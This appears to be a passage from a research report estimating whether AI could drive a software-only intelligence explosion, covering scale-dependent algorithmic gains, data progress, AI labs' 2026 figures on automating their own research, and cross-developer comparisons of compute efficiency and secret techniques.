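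Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the figures for the larger model have a problem. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, so by the preprint's definition their multipliers should be at least 1. Sparse attention reached a much lower loss, so the table may understate how much its usefulness increased.

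Sanderson and colleagues also estimated multipliers from other published work. They put the Transformer at 20x to 50x, mixture-of-experts models at 7x to 11x and sparse attention at 4.8x to 7x, and classify all three as scale-dependent. They estimate about 1.7x each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. They conclude that algorithmic progress would continue if compute stopped growing, but without many of the largest gains.

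### Whether small experiments can find the largest gains

Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the preprint, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which would make a software-only explosion harder. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run many small experiments, but they might reject the best ideas because those ideas look useless at small scale.

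In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a reader disputes its account of the history, arguing that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 operations or less, roughly ten million times smaller than a frontier training run in 2025. On this view, researchers only need to predict from small experiments that a technique will work well at large scale, even if it works less well at small scale.

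The comment is persuasive about these three techniques. The Transformer already beat the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, which also showed its steeper curve. A researcher could predict the memory savings from multi-query attention with arithmetic alone. But the largest single advances are probably the easiest to notice, as the comment concedes, so they may be a poor guide to the techniques that companies now keep secret. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale, so small experiments can overstate a technique's value as well as miss it.

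#### What a fixed stock of chips would do to progress

Even if AI researchers could identify good techniques with few resources, they would no longer get the gains that came automatically as training runs grew. Ho argues that existing growth models wrongly attribute those gains to research effort, so they overstate r. He thinks this makes an explosion less likely than he had believed, though still possible.

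Forethought estimates the size of the effect from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With growing compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months. If research effort was the same in both cases, r would be 46% lower with the fixed training runs. Davidson and Houlden had already cut their r by a similar proportion, from 3 to 1.7, to allow for the lack of new hardware scales. The calculation therefore supports their adjustment and doesn't justify a second one.

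Nearly all the progress at fixed compute in the 13-month figure comes from one discovery, the Transformer. An explosion might therefore depend on whether AI researchers could find another change of that size.

Past algorithmic progress at 10^18 operations may be weak evidence of how much progress is possible at much larger scales. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes a new set of techniques worthwhile, and that these sets may differ greatly in size. An explosion that began when companies could afford training runs of 10^32 operations might have many more techniques to discover than one that began at 10^27. Scale dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress.

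### What a rival with few chips would gain

The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured can be used to estimate roughly how much less a thief with few chips would gain from a scale-dependent technique. A thief who trained with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get a multiplier about a sixth as large, so a technique that gave the leader a 100x gain would give the thief about 17x. These are this report's own calculations, and they suggest that a shortage of chips would reduce the benefit of a secret technique with a very large gain but not eliminate it.

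The advantage of having more chips also grows when everyone adopts a technique whose gains increase with scale. Ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a Transformer. Publishing the Transformer therefore helped every developer, but those with the most compute gained the most. Scale dependence doesn't protect the leader in this way against a rival with as many chips, because that rival would get the full multiplier.

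Scale dependence could also affect how soon rivals rediscover a secret. Forethought points out that growing compute makes a scale-dependent technique harder to miss. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, rivals would lose this help and a secret might last longer. Faster research by the rivals' own AI systems would tend to shorten that time.

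### Better data and many small changes

Most of the experiments so far hold the training data fixed, so they can't show how much of the progress came from better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from better data. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and process text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about.

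In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data, 2019 recipe | 12.0x | 1.51x |
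| Newer recipe, 2019 data | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

The 15x in the last row is this report's own calculation from the yearly figure. It is well below the 44x from multiplying the first two rows. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the newer recipe saved little additional compute once the data had improved.

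The advantage of better data may also shrink at larger scales. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected data, whereas large models can learn from broader, messier data. A paper that Forethought cites found that filtering eventually becomes harmful as compute increases. Another, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, compared public web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 operations and found most of them within a factor of three of each other, although it claimed a 10x gain for its best dataset.

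Recipes saved compute, but Patel and Han think their main contribution was to make large training runs possible by preventing failures that never occur in small ones. An experiment with small models would not measure that benefit.

#### What this means for an explosion

If data drove most of the gains, a fixed stock of chips might be less of an obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Ho raises the possibility that better training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) could drive an explosion.

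But companies can refine a fixed collection of text only so far. Patel and Han mostly tested collections selected from the same web archive, and they did not test AI-generated text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several ways a data shortage might stop progress from accelerating, and concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

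How easily a rival could copy a gain from better data also depends on where the data came from. A rival that stole a filtering method could apply it to public web text. If the gain came from text or tasks that the leader had paid people to write, the rival would have to steal the data itself or pay for something similar.

#### Why small secrets add up to less than expected

Many small techniques could still add up to a valuable secret, especially since companies don't publish everything they use. Gundlach and colleagues accept that many less important techniques they did not test could explain part of the missing progress. Their study ends in 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Forethought expects the gains from that work to depend on scale too, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

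The experiments suggest that multiplying a company's small gains together overstates their combined value. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain from Gundlach and colleagues' techniques was about two-thirds of the sum of their separate gains, and Patel and Han's results give a similar fraction. With the same overlap, thirteen secret techniques worth 1.2x each would combine to about 5x instead of slightly more than 10x. If software improves 3x a year, that reduces their value from about 25 months of progress to about 18. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that secret techniques overlap as much as the public ones in the experiments, which might not be true of techniques that affect different stages of training.

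### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

Ho would like researchers to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' work with far more compute. Their project had little money for chips, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors of a type released in 2017. Larger runs would show whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing at the predicted rate. If it stopped growing after another two or three orders of magnitude of compute, scale would explain much less of the past progress, and a software-only explosion would look more plausible.

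Ho would also include data and post-training in the same experiments, to compare all the main sources of progress on one scale. Patel and Han suggest testing whether extending a small, high-quality collection with AI-generated text works better than training on the same text repeatedly. A positive result would make a data shortage less of a threat to an intelligence explosion. Ho also repeats a call he made earlier with Whitfill to test how researchers fare with less compute.

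None of these proposals would directly measure the value of a secret technique, because outside researchers can test only the ones they know about. Ho suspects that some researchers at AI companies may already have good answers to several of his questions.

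## What laboratories report about AI speeding up their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. These figures mainly concern the speed of progress. Developers call the feedback loop of AI helping to build better AI "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree on what counts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that the looser kind has been happening for years, since researchers already used each generation of models to help write code for the next. The stricter kind has not started. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated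 AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level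 5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but for now the 26% is its own estimate.

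A consistent bias in the judge would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise is probably real. But the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. The share can also jump when many tasks cross from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time, even if each changed only slightly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

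In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had stronger doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and Anthropic's framing, and that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

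### Why a 52x speed-up does not make research 52 times as fast

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

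The comparison between models is useful because the task stayed the same. The size of the speed-up is much less useful because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and engineers at a frontier company have presumably already found many of the easy optimizations in the code for their largest runs.

Even if the 52x carried over to every experiment, research as a whole would speed up far less. Suppose a researcher needs 100 hours to develop and test an idea: 40 hours of training runs, 30 hours of writing and fixing code, and 30 hours of choosing the idea, interpreting the results and reviewing the work. Making the training runs 52 times as fast cuts the 40 hours to 0.8. The idea then takes 60.8 hours in total, so research is 1.6 times as fast.

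This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster step took up, and s is how many times as fast that step becomes. The hours in the example are invented, but they show how little the size of s matters once it is large.

| What AI speeds up (original calculations) | Hours per idea | Overall speed-up |
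|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1x |
| Training runs, 52x | 60.8 | 1.6x |
| Training runs, without limit | 60 | 1.7x |
| Training runs, 52x, and coding, 10x | 33.8 | 3.0x |
| Training runs and coding, both without limit | 30 | 3.3x |

Speeding up a second step helps more than making the first one infinitely fast. Once both steps are faster, the 30 hours of judgement and review take up most of the time. Anthropic reports that something like this is already happening. It says that human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and that staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

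The law may understate the gain in one respect, because it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. If training runs became very cheap, researchers would probably run more of them and spend less time choosing which to run.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

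The phrase "under human direction" in the definition matters because OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and they rarely did high-level planning. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work. In June, agents were still doing less work than people, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer. Use varies widely among researchers who use coding agents. The median researcher in this group uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth.

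These are measures of effort, and a day of agent work may produce much less than a day of a researcher's work. The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of output, and it reached a record high in August, but OpenAI notes that researchers also had more compute by then. These numbers don't measure how many more useful experiments AI enables with the same compute, which is the relevant figure for a software-only explosion.

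### Carrying out research and judging it

The clearest successes come from research in which a fixed score measures progress. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

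The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which also happens with algorithmic techniques tested only at small scale.

An outside test had a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the contrast suggests that agents do much better when a computer can score the result than when an expert must judge whether the work is sound.

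Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred those from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time.

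Those percentages overstate how well the model's judgement compares with researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the human's decision had room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but in these tests it was still much worse than that of researchers at their best.

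### Whether progress itself has sped up

The most direct evidence on the overall pace comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

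METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement is also that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

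METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes roughly 80% of it to AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

In informal polls, staff reported much larger gains. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but they conflict less with a doubling of overall research speed than they appear to. By Amdahl's law, if about 52% of the research process became 12 times faster and the rest didn't speed up, the whole process would be 1.9 times faster.

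#### Reconciling METR with Anthropic's own findings

In a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares successive estimates of the speed-up in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

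Much of the remaining difference comes from the words "due to AI". By this report's calculation, if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.4x and 2.4x at the ends of METR's confidence interval. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, but a twofold acceleration due to AI is well within the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

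A doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a larger speed-up in software. If chips supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that half continued at its old pace, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9x. This is another original calculation, and it is rough because points on a benchmark index may not correspond neatly to effective compute. A 2.8x speed-up would already exceed the bottom of the 2x to 32x range that Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation.

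#### A single step or a continuing climb

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that progress has not kept accelerating. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, accepts that the public models could support this view, since they might show one jump with Mythos and otherwise a steady pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Other well-informed people had also expected a smaller speed-up. By Mowshowitz's account, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

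The unreleased models make a recent speed-up more likely, but they don't show that the feedback loop sustains itself. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then gave no further speed-up, Anthropic would keep making two years of progress, measured at the old pace, every year. An average over a single year isn't enough to tell whether the pace is steady like this or still rising.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

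METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The finding is about a company that can keep adding chips, so it is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion.

### What outsiders cannot see

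Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see the 1.9x estimate but little of the basis for it. METR had access to Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, which could help show how much of the acceleration came from better software and whether new gains were getting harder to find. Outsiders still have to infer both from published models.

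In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently believes rivals could use the information, which is some evidence that its secrets are valuable. It doesn't show how valuable they are, since a company about to sell shares to the public has reason to protect even modest advantages. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

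Voluntary reports can also be too cautious. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the current acceleration. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise their models' capabilities, but they may also want to avoid alarming regulators or triggering commitments in their own safety policies, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

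METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues found no frontier laboratory that systematically reports how much research it has automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would be especially informative, because a company could automate nearly all its coding while people still supplied every important idea. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report.

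Public benchmarks show an acceleration only after a delay. One of the models METR examined finished training in July and was still unreleased when the report came out in November. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month delay hides progress that would previously have taken nearly six months.

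## Comparisons between developers: how large private advantages have been

Outsiders can compare how well different companies' models perform for the compute used to train them, even though they can't test techniques they don't know about. If one company regularly gets better results from the same compute, it probably has knowledge, data or skills that others lack. These comparisons are better evidence of the value of secrets than of the speed of progress.

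### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and calculated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They then fitted this equation:

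ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, and ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 therefore gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that the effect is worth:

compute multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.79)

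Microsoft's effect is 1.41, for example, so small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match its scores.

| Part of the equation | What it captures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger models and more training text | 1,321x between the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Period effect | Techniques that spread across the whole field | 7.5x over the study |
| Company effect | Lasting differences in algorithms, data, teacher models and engineering | 2.3x to about 61x, relative to small developers |
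| Remainder | Whatever sets one model apart from others by the same company | 41x between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

All of the 7.5x in shared progress came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second. The estimate shows no further gain between the second period and the third, which began in July 2024. One possible reason is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which many companies were focusing on by then.

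The company effects vary a lot, and some are estimated more precisely than others. Most of the multipliers and all of the ranges in the next table are this report's own calculations from the regression's coefficients. The ranges are rough because they leave out the uncertainty in the 0.79.

| Company | Multiplier relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61x | 41x to 92x |
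| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

If the regression estimates are right, OpenAI gets 4.6 times as much from its compute as DeepSeek, equivalent to about 17 months of software progress at 3x a year. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have such wide ranges that they are almost uninformative, and these are the companies whose secrets would matter most in an intelligence explosion. The three companies released few models in the period and don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of it.

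### How much compute explains at the frontier

The study's main conclusion is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and company effects explain 14%. The higher figure comes from splitting the best models' scores into the parts explained by each factor. Compute's share is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of difficult maths problems, compute's shares were 75% and 73%.

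According to the study, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That difference alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed, so the regression assigns GPT-4.5 an unusually low efficiency.

GPT-4.5 may look inefficient because the study's estimate of its training compute, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even at the top of both ranges, with every chip running at its full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be only about 1.4 × 10^27. Mid-range values and a more realistic 35% of rated speed give about 2.3 × 10^26, roughly a seventeenth of the study's figure.

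The study also assumes that extra compute helps large and small models equally. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only major developers' larger models, tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. The next table shows how each of these changes would affect the comparison.

| Contribution to the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds | Published result | Lower compute for GPT-4.5 (original calculation) | Effects from larger models only (original calculation) |
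|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Company effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With both changes, compute would contribute about 1.2 of the 2.5. This figure is only rough, because correcting the compute data would also change the other estimates. Compute is still the largest contribution in every version, so the qualitative finding looks sound, but I would not rely on a figure as high as 80% to 90%.

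### Secrets that the regression would miss

A company effect reflects private data and distillation from larger teacher models as well as secret algorithms. The regression doesn't count the teacher's compute, so a company that uses distillation looks more efficient than it is. This may partly explain why company effects matter most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the study period, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally.

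The regression can also miss valuable secrets. It estimates a single effect for each company over two and a half years, so if a company kept a major secret for six months before everyone copied it, the gain would appear mostly in the residual and in shared progress. The first reasoning models probably followed this pattern, and the main results exclude them. Mertens and colleagues report that adding ten reasoning models makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

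Comparisons between companies also measure only net differences. Suppose two companies have the same chips, and each has secrets worth 10x that the other lacks. Their models would perform equally well, yet either company could gain up to 10x by stealing from the other. In the spring of 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That gap is equivalent to roughly two months of progress, but the companies could still have many secrets worth stealing from each other.

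Above all, compute dominated the results because it grew so much, and in a software-only intelligence explosion it wouldn't grow at all. The data also end in March 2025, before AI did much of the research. The study is good evidence that secrets mattered less than compute at the frontier in those years, but their relative importance could be very different once AI systems make most of the discoveries.

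### How quickly rivals match the leader

Another way to judge private advantages is to measure how long they last. Most such measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025 and, in a later estimate, four months behind from January to May 2026.

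Epoch estimated the four-month lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher.

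Other measurements give similar results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of benchmarks for each period of AI development. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, covers only cyber security tasks.

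| Source | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, in December 2026 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6, compared with Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | GLM-5.2, compared with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

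Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and its rivals then work out how and copy it. They argue that the time to catch up has halved with each period. But the latest halving, from 8.5 months to 4.8, depends on treating Claude Opus 4.5 as the model to match. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

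### Why a capability lag is not an algorithmic lead

The four-month lag reflects differences in compute as well as algorithms, because developers of open models usually have much less compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead means having about 2.2 times as much of it. If the leader also has ten times as much physical compute, the follower must be using its own compute about 4.6 times as efficiently as the leader (original calculation). Followers are unlikely to have algorithms that much better than the leader's. More plausibly, they gain from training on the leader's outputs, and their benchmark scores overstate their general ability. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones.

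A large advantage in compute also doesn't always give a developer a much more capable model. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok 4 scores within a point of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later, although xAI used about 120 times as much training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch thinks xAI probably used its compute inefficiently.

Public lags also leave out the time companies keep finished models to themselves. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. If a leader waits 114 days to release a model and its follower releases at once, a public lag of four months means the leader was almost eight months ahead.

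#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, shows how much these comparisons depend on the method. Its multiplier of 2.3x is the lowest of the ten companies in the regression, yet it is best known for doing more with less compute. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 3 to 15 times fewer than the 1 to 5 × 10^25 it estimates for GPT-4o.

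Ordinary software progress of 3x a year would have saved about 2x over those seven months. The remaining 1.5x to 8x could come from DeepSeek's own inventions, from techniques that other companies found first, or from training on other models' outputs. The regression is consistent with this, because its range for DeepSeek extends to 8x and it averages over all the company's models in the sample.

DeepSeek's next model, R1, was one of the first reasoning models to follow OpenAI's o1. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the equivalent closed model when it came out in January 2025, the same number of days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 still trailed o1 by 12 points, and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May, after 8.5 months. These two estimates of how long OpenAI kept its advantage over DeepSeek in reasoning differ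 by a factor of two.

### Why following can cost less than leading

A company at the frontier has to find out what works, which takes most of its research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch estimates that only about 10% of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the end of the year.

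In principle, a rival that already knew what worked could skip the search and pay only for the final runs. In practice it would have to repeat some of the work to fill in missing details. The saving shrinks quickly as the share it must repeat grows:

| Share of the search that the follower repeats (original calculations) | Follower's cost compared with the leader's | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10x |
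| A quarter | 32% | 3x |
| Half | 55% | 1.8x |

Even the saving in the bottom row would be large on a budget of billions of dollars. A list of failed ideas could also be valuable to a rival, which could then avoid testing them.

If followers need less experimentation, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for this pattern in the accounts of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

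| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded, and Denain and Wu had to guess much of the training compute for those models. They consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

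The shares could also hide a real saving. If MiniMax saved on its search and also trained smaller models, its spending on both would fall and the share might hardly change. MiniMax spent about $110 million on everything except final training runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, 41 times as much. But MiniMax's models were also less capable, so the difference isn't all due to imitation.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

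Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. Such a developer could invent better techniques, copy the leaders' techniques, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these can close the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than it helps the leaders.

Companies with more chips probably have an advantage in inventing new algorithms. They can run more experiments, and they gain more from techniques whose multipliers grow with scale. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A shortage of chips may push researchers towards bold ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known techniques, but Google and OpenAI developed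 most of the major advances in language models, including reasoning models.

#### Copying techniques

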